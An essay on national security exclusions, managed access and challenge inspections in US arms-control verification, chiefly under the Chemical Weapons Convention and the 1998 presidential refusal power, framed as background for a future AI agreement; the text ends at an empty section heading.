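# National security exclusions and managed access in US verification commitments, and what they imply for an AI agreement

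## Why inspection agreements limit what inspectors may see

When governments agree to limit or ban a weapon, they often also agree to let inspectors visit places where someone could make or store it, but rarely without conditions. A carve-out is any provision that lets the state being inspected withhold places, information or activities from inspectors. The United States has secured carve-outs for its own nuclear and chemical sites while often pressing for wide access to sites elsewhere. Defenders of carve-outs argue that the United States would otherwise have accepted no inspection. Critics answer that a state can use a carve-out to hide a forbidden activity as easily as a legitimate secret.

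### What verification involves

Verification is how one country assesses whether another is keeping to an agreement. It starts with monitoring, the collection of facts. States do much of this from outside each other's territory, using satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which arms controllers call national technical means. On-site inspections can find what these methods cannot detect, but they need the other side's consent. Officials then have to judge whether the evidence shows compliance, a step that the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* treats as political rather than technical. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, makes the same distinction between gathering information and judging compliance. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident of detecting militarily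 significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, a standard that does not require certainty.

Governments can therefore bargain over how much doubt to tolerate. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. Both were political judgments, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

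Most of the background comes from two treaties and the organisations that police them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which undertake to pursue disarmament. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civil nuclear activities stay peaceful. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, enforces the ban with roughly 100 inspectors.

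Checking a site that a state has declared is much easier than establishing that the state has no others. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon in the early 1990s by working at secret facilities, while IAEA safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material) concentrated on the declared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that governments responded by negotiating Additional Protocols, which widen what a state declares and where inspectors may go. Chemical weapons inspectors met a similar problem in Syria. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared Syrian stockpile by 2014, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) notes that Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. Checking for undeclared activity means letting inspectors into places the state never listed, including military bases and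 private factories, which hold secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their arms because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms limits are rare, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

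Their model has two states. A monitors, and B could arm in secret. In each period B can pay a cost $k$ for an attempt that succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$, which rises as B opens up. A deal creates a surplus $S$, because the two sides save what they would have spent on arming or fighting. B has no reason to cheat covertly if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W-V).$$

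Here $\delta$ discounts future payoffs, $W$ is B's expected payoff from a conflict once armed, and $V$ is its payoff under punishment. The left side is the reward B forfeits, weighted by the chance that the attempt is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the result or because A detects it through monitoring. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

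There is also a maximum that B will reveal. The more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, and the maximum is the point beyond which A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum.

In this model, a high enough chance of getting caught deters B from cheating, because he is better off inside the deal than outside it. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be perfect, which leaves room for carve-outs, at least in principle. But the model represents openness with a single number, and real carve-outs differ in how much detection they sacrifice to protect secrets. A crude one reduces A's chance of catching a violation about as much as it protects B's secrets, while a better one protects the secrets and barely reduces that chance.

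In the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. Moscow refused, and American policymakers concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors get near stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles made there. Officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a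 plant in Utah.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon and partly on the country being inspected. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon, are typically large, few and slow. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, needs little room and resembles conventional explosives testing, so inspectors looking for it would have to search many military bases. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the factories. A country may also want to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

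Companies have secrets too, and a firm that loses a manufacturing process to a competitor gets nothing from the treaty in exchange. Baker's review of nuclear negotiations found pressure to protect commercial as well as state secrets, and to keep national industries competitive. This pressure is likely to be greatest where civilian and military work share equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dual-use problem, and Daley sees it again in data centres for training AI.

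Iraq is the most troubling case because its government had no banned weapons but behaved as if it did. Inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and Washington was trying to have him overthrown. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators established that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between transparency and security. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a government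 working to remove Saddam might have gone to war even if inspectors had found nothing. The case does show that a state that refuses an inspection has something to protect, which may or may not be something the treaty forbids.

### Why carve-outs matter in Washington

The United States has long both sought and feared intrusive inspection. A 1951 CIA report that Coe and Vaynman cite found that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would put more American secrets at risk. That worry has political force because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 vote. A carve-out from inspection is one way to win the last few votes. The Senate may also attach conditions to its consent, as it first did with the Jay Treaty of 1795. The President must then accept them or decline to ratify, according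 to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022).

Arms control treaties can fail in the Senate or pass by a small margin. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. In 2010 it approved New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. Some critics of New START objected that its inspections might yield too little information about Russia, while others objected that they might give Russia too much information about the United States.

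Inspection on American soil also raises a legal objection. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, observes that the Constitution appears to bind treaties as it binds other federal acts. The objection became pressing in 1997, when the Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention and its challenge inspections, which are short-notice site visits requested by one party that suspects another of a violation. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens’ Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) quoted Judge Robert Bork's warning that a foreign state could force an inspection of an American facility without the grounds a search warrant requires. Testimony published by the Cato Institute cited Yoo's view that it was unclear whether the Supreme Court would allow such inspections without a warrant,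 and argued that the Court would probably find them unconstitutional.

Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms won a compromise that required inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refused entry. They would need a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection and an administrative warrant, which is easier to obtain, for a routine one. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* still objected that government contractors would have no right to refuse, and that inspections could take private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. A column from the Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative campaign group, went further and warned of officials inspecting American homes on demand, though the warrant requirement addresses most of that concern.

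Such conditions influenced votes. In the Congressional Record, Senator Grams of Minnesota described serious reservations about the convention but supported it with all 33 conditions before the Senate. Another senator argued, also in the Congressional Record, that staying out was the greater danger because the convention's executive council might rule on a surprise inspection of an American facility with no American taking part.

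Congress has written both verification and limits on inspectors' access into law. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report how far each arms control agreement can be verified. *Procedures for complementary access* makes IAEA visits to American sites subject to any warrant and to the government's right to limit access. When a treaty is reciprocal, the same rules must meet both demands, and the other side can use every protection the United States obtains.

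### Exclusion, refusal and managed access

Suppose a lease forbids dogs and lets the landlord check for them. The tenant keeps private papers in the study and could protect them in several ways.

A national security exclusion takes activities, places or information outside an agreement altogether, and the inspected state decides what to exclude. A lease would work the same way if it exempted the study from the landlord's inspections and let the tenant decide which room counted as the study. Under the Department of Commerce's regulations for IAEA visits, the United States may exclude whatever its government determines would give the agency access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them.

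Or the lease might cover every room but let the tenant turn the landlord away from the study on a given day. This is refusal of a particular inspection. The lease still covers the study, and the landlord can ask again or draw his own conclusions from the refusal.

The tenant might instead let the landlord into the study after putting the papers in a drawer and covering the computer screen. Managed access works in a similar way. Inspectors enter under negotiated restrictions meant to protect secrets while still answering the compliance question. Under the American regulations, a government team accompanies the IAEA inspectors and applies the restrictions. It may do so for safety, to protect commercial information, to keep sensitive nuclear know-how from spreading, or to protect activities of direct national security significance. The last of these grounds also justifies an exclusion, so for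 some sites the government can choose between admitting inspectors under restrictions and keeping them out.

### Four questions for comparing carve-outs

A government that decides for itself what to exclude from inspection can exclude too much. Having to negotiate with inspectors or persuade an international council limits that freedom, but it also increases the risk of exposing a secret the government had good reason to keep, so security agencies prefer to make the decision themselves.

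If an inspected state doesn't explain why it limits access, others may conclude that it is hiding violations, as American officials did about Iraq. But requiring an explanation can expose part of the secret, because saying why a building is sensitive tells an adversary where to look.

Some agreements require a state that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. Without this duty, a refusal can end the inquiry. Baker finds such a duty in the Additional Protocol, under which a state that cannot open a location must try without delay to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or in some other way. The IAEA can also report a state whose compliance it cannot verify, without proving a violation, though Baker notes that in practice it tends to wait for fairly clear evidence.

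How much an exclusion matters depends partly on how much of the prohibited activity could fit inside what the state withholds. A locked room can hide activity that a covered screen cannot. It also depends on what scale of evasion would be militarily significant, as a study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, put it. A limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped battleships without inspections, since a ship that took years to build, usually in the open, was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. For a state that already has fissile material, a single excluded military base might be enough to hide the work of turning it into a bomb.

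## Chemical weapons challenge inspections: access negotiated at the site

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state must let the inspectors in, but it negotiates with them at the site over what they may see. The United States had originally asked for far more access than this.

### From "any time, any place" to managed access

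In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty, CD/500, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where about 40 countries were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The draft provided for challenge inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal. Smithson recalls in *Still Rudderless* that it shocked other governments. Until then they had monitored arms control agreements only from a distance, and Washington and Moscow had not yet exchanged even a routine inspection.

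The reason to ask for such broad access is that a commercial chemical plant can switch to making warfare agents. The world has tens of thousands of such plants, and satellites can rarely detect the switch. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the congressional intelligence committees, concluded that confidence in the treaty would depend on being able to inspect any such plant.

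But the American draft would have opened American sites to inspection on the same terms, including bases and laboratories that had nothing to do with chemicals. Pentagon and intelligence officials raised the objection that had defeated the "anytime anywhere" proposal in the missile talks. In July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing inspections that the inspected state could restrict to protect its secrets.

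The large American chemical companies supported the treaty, but they expected inspection teams to include people from rival economies who might collect trade secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this risk was manageable, because companies could cover sensitive equipment and industrial spies had so many other methods that inspections might add only marginally to the threat. It also expected few challenge inspections at ordinary chemical plants, because routine inspections would cover those and no government would want to "waste" a challenge on them. Defence contractors had a harder choice, because they had to decide whether to make expensive preparations for an inspection that would probably never happen.

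Challenge inspections were among the last disputes the negotiators settled. The end of the Cold War and alarm at Iraq helped them reach agreement. Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran and threatened to use them in the 1991 Gulf War. The talks ended in September 1992, and governments began signing the convention in January 1993. The final text kept "any place" but replaced "any time" with a timetable that can keep inspectors out of a suspect building for four and a half days. The inspected country must admit the inspectors but may negotiate how much they see.

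### An inspection by the clock

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets out the rules, and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces them. A government that suspects a violation sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The request gives the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport) and the size and type of the site. It must also describe the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion.

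A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote to stop it (*The CWC challenge inspection scheme*). The council has 12 hours to vote, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). No citizen of either country may serve on the inspection team, though the accuser may send an observer.

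For a site that the inspected state has never declared, the outer limits are as follows.

| Hours from the team's arrival at the point of entry | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
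| 36 hours after | The inspected state brings the team to the perimeter, and the team starts monitoring the exits |
| 108 hours after | Talks on the perimeter end (they may last 72 hours from the team's arrival there), and the inspected state gives access inside |
| 192 hours after | The inspection, which may last 84 hours, ends unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the line around the area that inspectors may ask to enter. The accuser draws it first, at least ten metres outside any building. If the inspected state objects, it can propose another line, but that line must enclose the whole of the original. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, imagines the Syrian government answering a request with a much narrower perimeter, which Part X would not have allowed. An uncooperative state would more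 plausibly propose a wider one, which keeps inspectors further from the sensitive buildings while they wait and, as Greengarden notes, gives a violator more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the inspected state's line becomes final, so that state loses nothing by holding out. It must still give access within the area the accuser asked for.

Exit monitoring is meant to stop a violator from using this time to empty the building. Once at the perimeter, inspectors can photograph traffic, keep logs and search departing vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not search people leaving on foot or in private cars. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

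With the minimum notice, a full day can also pass between when a government learns which site is under suspicion and when it has to start recording vehicles. For up to another day after that, the only record may be the government's own. A few lorries could remove a stock of filled shells in that time.

Removing every trace of production is harder, and how much harder depends on the chemical. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. Chlorine evaporates quickly and leaves very little behind. Inspectors delayed by four and a half days might therefore lose little evidence at a nerve agent plant but nearly all of it at a chlorine store.

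The timetable is much tighter for declared sites. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and, at most of these sites, must get access after a briefing of no more than three hours. The slower timetable applies to undeclared sites, where a government would be more likely to hide a weapons programme.

### What the inspectors may see

Part X gives both the inspectors and the inspected state grounds for their positions when they negotiate access at the site. Paragraph 38 requires the state to provide access inside the perimeter, but lets the two sides negotiate how much access inspectors get to any particular place. Paragraph 41 requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional rules on property and searches. That wording accommodated the Fourth Amendment objections that American critics later raised in the Senate debate.

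The same paragraph gives the inspected state the right to take any measures it needs to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. This right is narrower than a national security exclusion because the building remains subject to inspection. Part X does not let the state refuse an inspection outright, but Congress gave the President that power in 1998.

Paragraph 48 lists seven measures an inspected state may take, and the list is open-ended:

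- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment
- covering particular pieces of equipment, such as computers or electronic systems
- logging off computers and switching off devices that display data
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists, or what those chemicals break down into
- letting inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, known as random selective access
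- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to some parts of the site

Some of these measures barely hinder the inspectors, who probably do not need to read the covered computer screens to find out whether a plant makes sarin. Restricted sampling also works well at most sites, because a test that reports only whether listed chemicals are present will not reveal the recipe for a new drug or rocket fuel. But it would not detect chlorine, which is not on the lists because industry uses it so widely. Chlorine was used in most of the chemical attacks in Syria.

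Random selective access costs more, and the cost is easy to work out. Suppose a site has $N$ buildings, banned work is going on in $m$ of them, and inspectors enter $k$ chosen at random. The chance that they enter at least one of the guilty buildings is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

If inspectors choose five of 20 buildings at random and one contains prohibited work, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing that building. If three buildings contain the work, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to about 60 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single such building, the inspectors would have to enter 19 of the 20, which would leave only one building protected. The state can apply the same principle inside a building. If the work fills one room in one building, and the state opens only half the rooms in each of the five chosen, the chance of finding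 it falls to 12.5 per cent.

These figures assume that inspectors choose buildings at random. If intelligence has narrowed the search to eight buildings, choosing five of them gives a 62.5 per cent chance of including the right one. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a 25 per cent chance might deter a government that values the treaty, but it might not deter one that already expects to fight a war.

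Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer other means of clearing up the suspicion. This duty applies to each building, container or vehicle that inspectors could not fully examine, and to anything the state has covered (paragraph 49). The state can meet it by, for example, lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway (paragraph 50).

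A state can meet this duty badly, because the inspectors cannot force entry and the state decides how much of a covered object to reveal. An official protecting a secret radar and an official hiding a nerve agent reactor would both cite national security, so the ban on concealing violations does not help the inspectors tell them apart. But the official with the radar can usually find some way to show that it is not a chemical reactor, while the official with the reactor will run out of offers sooner. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the team received, so the Executive Council would at least learn if the state had covered many objects and rejected many of the team's suggestions.

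The inspectors must use only the methods they need to settle the suspicion, start with the least intrusive ones, and discard any material that turns out to be irrelevant. They must also consider any changes to their plan that the inspected state proposes, at any stage.

Time spent on this bargaining comes out of the 84 hours allowed for the inspection, and American conduct at ordinary inspections shows how petty it can become. During the OPCW's first visits to the United States in 1997, Smithson reports, inspectors arrived with the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been officially approved. On another occasion the escorts turned equipment back because the official list gave a different name for the tape sealing it. Both sides later admitted mistakes, and the Americans became more helpful,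 even lending equipment. But nobody had accused the United States of anything at those sites, and a government facing an accusation would have more reason to be difficult.

### What the trial inspections found

Since no real challenge inspection has taken place, the best evidence on managed access comes from rehearsals. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trials, some with OPCW staff. Tucker's report includes the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from trials at British government facilities. A main aim of those trials was to find ways to protect military and intelligence secrets.

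Walker's first conclusion was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the site has prepared carefully. If he is right, a state has little need to exclude inspectors entirely, because covers and escorts can protect even its most secret buildings. The finding has some weight because it came from a government with nuclear weapons and many secrets to protect. Still, "some form of access" might mean a glance from the doorway, which would protect the secret but perhaps do nothing to reduce the suspicion.

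Walker also advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no specific security concern, because this builds credibility for when they do. But when a host seemed too helpful, inspectors grew suspicious and felt they were being led. He told inspectors to look for anomalies, follow paper trails and ask for explanations, and not to let instrument work dominate the visit. Tucker likewise thought a team was unlikely to find filled munitions but might well find a pattern of discrepancies that pointed strongly to a violation.

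The trials were a better test of whether managed access protects secrets than of whether it exposes cheating, because Britain had no chemical weapons to hide. The teams also had only about ten people, while a large military or industrial complex might need several times as many. At Tucker's workshop in Washington in May 2002, 28 experts worked through a fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, but each of the two airlines flying to the country could take only ten on a flight, and most seats for the coming week were already booked.

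In its annual readiness note, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the OPCW was still asking members for help with aircraft at short notice. Of its 193 members, 51 had not yet designated points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW nevertheless considers itself ready, and it trains inspectors for challenge inspections every year.

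### Why nobody has asked for one

No member requested a challenge inspection between the convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the same OPCW note, and no request has become public since. Sudan is the most obvious recent candidate, and Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) urged members to support a challenge inspection there. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States, which accuses the Sudanese government of using chemical weapons in 2024, added sanctions in July 2026 and demanded "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection, which Sudan would have had no right to refuse, but apparently did not.

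Iran is an older example. By 2002, Washington had repeatedly accused it of violating the convention, and the United States (2025) was still doing so in its statement to the Executive Council.

One reason not to request a challenge inspection is that the request publicly accuses another member. John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, complained in 2002 that some members treated requests as an abuse of political power. The accused state can also request an inspection in return. Tucker lists fear of such retaliation among the factors that would influence a request, and Cuba had alleged violations at the American base at Guantanamo Bay. A request can also expose the accuser's secrets, because it must include the information behind the suspicion, which may reveal an informant or an intercepted call.

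Sanctions have some of the same political drawbacks, however, and the United States has imposed them on Sudan twice. A government that has already made its accusation publicly has little diplomatic embarrassment left to avoid, so fear of an inconclusive result seems the better explanation. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official whom Greengarden quotes, warned that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit it.

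Something close to this happened at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year. The first took place in February 2017, more than five weeks after the OPCW notified the Syrian government, and inspectors did not see every area. They found no listed chemicals or activity that broke the convention on that visit or on the second, in November. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States and its allies fired 76 missiles at the centre.

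Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Its short notice would have been an improvement on five weeks. But two inspections had just found nothing at a site Washington believed was in violation, and it had little reason to expect a third to find anything, especially if the substance was chlorine. A third clean report would also have made the missile strike harder to justify.

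Governments have also found other ways to send inspectors. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, and it has carried out special operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) describes a request from Ukraine's government for help with samples it had collected after an incident near the village of Mariivka. A state that invites inspectors onto its own territory avoids the confrontation of a challenge inspection, and usually avoids a dispute over access.

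These channels replace only part of what a challenge inspection could do. They mostly establish whether someone used a chemical weapon, and seldom where it came from. When the OPCW confirmed that riot control grenades had been found on the Ukrainian front, it stressed that tracing their origin had never been part of its mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. An invitation also doesn't help when the suspect government controls the site. SIPRI notes that members tried for a decade to bring Syria into compliance and failed, and that this changed only when a new government promised full cooperation in 2025. Even then, the two sides postponed a visit to one suspected location until the Syrian authorities could guarantee the inspectors' safety, according to OPCW (2026).

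Money may now be a further obstacle, since a large unplanned inspection would be hard to afford. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. But the shortage cannot explain why the organisation received no requests in the many years when it had more money.

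Managed access probably plays an indirect part. It makes an inconclusive result more likely, since a team that has spent days outside the perimeter and then entered five of 20 buildings cannot establish whether the site complies, and the accused government will claim vindication anyway. But incomplete access has not stopped governments from sending inspectors by other routes. The council continued the visits to Barzah even though the first had missed parts of the site. Managed access should also reduce the fear of a retaliatory inspection, because a government can cover its own equipment. The 1984 American draft would not have given it that protection.

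## The 1998 US statute that lets the President refuse a chemical inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state restrict what inspectors see, but not refuse the inspection. In October 1998 Congress gave the President the power to refuse, in section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. The Act also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad and requires the government to get a warrant when an owner refuses entry. The Senate had demanded those two limits when it approved the treaty in 1997. Congress added the refusal power later, and of the three provisions it conflicts most directly with the treaty.

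### What the Senate demanded in 1997

A reservation is a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles and allows them to its annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's purpose. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) describes a condition in which the Senate claimed a constitutional right to attach reservations despite Article XXII, though it did not attach any.

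The Senate relied instead on conditions addressed to the President. Its resolution reached the floor with 33 conditions, 28 of which the White House and senators had already agreed on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Clinton (1997) wrote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the version passed by 74 votes to 26 contained 28 conditions, and he promised to carry them out.

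The Senate wanted tougher inspections abroad and more protection from them at home, but none of its conditions let the President refuse an inspection. Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, which Clinton did in *House Document 105-77*. Condition 28 required warrants. Under Condition 13, if the President had persuasive information that another member was violating the convention in a way that threatened American security, he had to urgently seek a challenge inspection in that country.

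The 1998 Act set out a procedure for meeting the warrant condition. For a routine inspection, the warrant is close to a formality, because the judge must issue it promptly once the government swears that the convention covers the site and that the OPCW chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, the U.S. Code requires probable cause, and the government must give the judge the accusing country's evidence along with any other evidence of a violation.

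Under the treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it, but at an American site whose owner objects, it goes ahead only if a judge finds probable cause. A foreign government whose suspicion rested on an intercepted call might not be willing to share enough about the call to persuade the judge.

The rule matters mainly at private sites, since the government can consent to inspections of its own sites. Private sites include those of defence contractors, and the Act forbids the government to require contractors to waive constitutional rights as a condition of a contract. Companies can also sue the United States for compensation if inspectors disclose their trade secrets. These provisions answer most of the Fourth and Fifth Amendment objections that conservative groups had raised.

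### How the refusal power became law

Both houses of Congress passed bills containing the refusal power in 1997 but did not agree on a final text. The House had attached its version to sanctions on foreign firms that helped Iran build missiles. The Senate passed this combined bill by 90 votes to 4 on 22 May 1998 (Congressional Record, 1998). Clinton vetoed it on 23 June, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. In October Congress put the chemical provisions into a large spending bill, which the Senate passed by 65 votes to 29 and Clinton signed immediately. Congress has not amended section 307 since.

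We can't infer much about support for the refusal power from either vote. By 1998 the United States was violating the convention because it had no law requiring companies to report their chemicals. Senator Joseph Biden opposed the power in the May debate but wanted the chemical provisions to pass. The administration had told him that enacting them was more important than correcting their faults. One senator called the chemical legislation "all wrong" but promised to vote for it, citing the American violation and pressure on the chemical industry from trading partners.

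Section 307, a single sentence, lets the President refuse a request to inspect any American facility if he decides that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The threat need only be possible, and the President alone makes that judgment. His power to refuse is not limited to challenge inspections or military sites. The section does not require him to explain a refusal or to offer inspectors another way to resolve their suspicion.

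Congress did not require the President to give reasons for refusing an inspection, though it required reasons elsewhere in the same Act. A President who waives sanctions on a country that helped to leak American trade secrets must send Congress a written certification with his reasons. The Act also requires an annual report on inspections, which must list any that other countries disrupted or delayed but need not list those that the President refused.

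The only restraint in section 307 is its opening phrase, which requires a refusal to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". A President could satisfy this by asserting that the site had nothing to do with chemical weapons, which is what the inspectors would have come to check.

### Whether a refusal would break the treaty

A flat refusal would almost certainly breach the convention. The protective measures that Part X allows can limit access within the perimeter but cannot substitute for access. Biden told the Senate that, with few exceptions, denying a duly authorised inspection would violate the convention. One exception might be a request that did not meet the convention's requirements.

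The warrant rule is easier to defend than Section 307. Part X allows for constitutional rules on searches, so the United States could cite the treaty if a judge refused a warrant, though it would still have to offer other proof of compliance. Section 307 has no such support in the treaty, because it depends on the President's view of national security rather than on constitutional rights.

A refusal under section 307 would be lawful under US law but not under international law. When a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts generally apply the statute, so a company or a foreign government would have little hope of getting a refusal overturned there. International law does not accept a domestic statute as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Having the power is probably not itself a breach, because section 307 permits refusals but does not require them, and a President who never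 used it could meet every American obligation.

The penalty for refusing an inspection might also be small. Member states can suspend a violator's privileges and refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Theodor Rebarber of the Heritage Foundation raised this problem in 1994 as a reason to doubt that the convention would restrain any of the council's permanent members. He went further than section 307 and wanted a new treaty that would let the United States keep chemical weapons and exempt it from all intrusive inspections.

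### A power held in reserve

According to Smithson, administration officials defended section 307 as boilerplate that would protect the country from frivolous requests, and said that no President would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici replied that a power nobody meant to use would only encourage other countries to adopt a similar one. Smithson added that the convention already has penalties for frivolous requests.

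The convention's safeguard against frivolous requests is incomplete, because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes within hours to stop it. If a rival named a very sensitive laboratory and the council let the request stand, the United States would have to rely on managed access. Managed access worked in the British trials when sites had prepared carefully, but this laboratory might not have done so. Withdrawing from the treaty takes 90 days, which would be too slow to prevent the inspection. Section 307 lets the President refuse the inspection in that rare case.

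The White House accepted the sample ban and the warrant rule before the Senate voted on the treaty, so they were concessions made for ratification. Supporters could also defend the power in section 307 this way, but the argument is less convincing because the power was not among the conditions. Biden did describe the implementing bill as a compromise between the treaty's supporters and opponents, so the power may have helped to pass the law that American companies needed before they could report their chemicals. But the objections came from members of Congress, and the agencies with the most secrets do not seem to have asked for the power. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, Smithson's 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's own protections.

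The harm done by an unused power depends on how governments would interpret a refusal. As long as refusals are unheard of and clearly unlawful, other states would probably take one as a sign of guilt, as American officials did when Iraq obstructed inspectors, and a cheat would gain little by refusing. If dozens of countries had a law like section 307, a refusal might look like the routine use of a legal right, and a cheat who refused would draw much less suspicion. The critics' case therefore depends largely on whether other countries have copied the American law.

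### How inspections in the United States have gone

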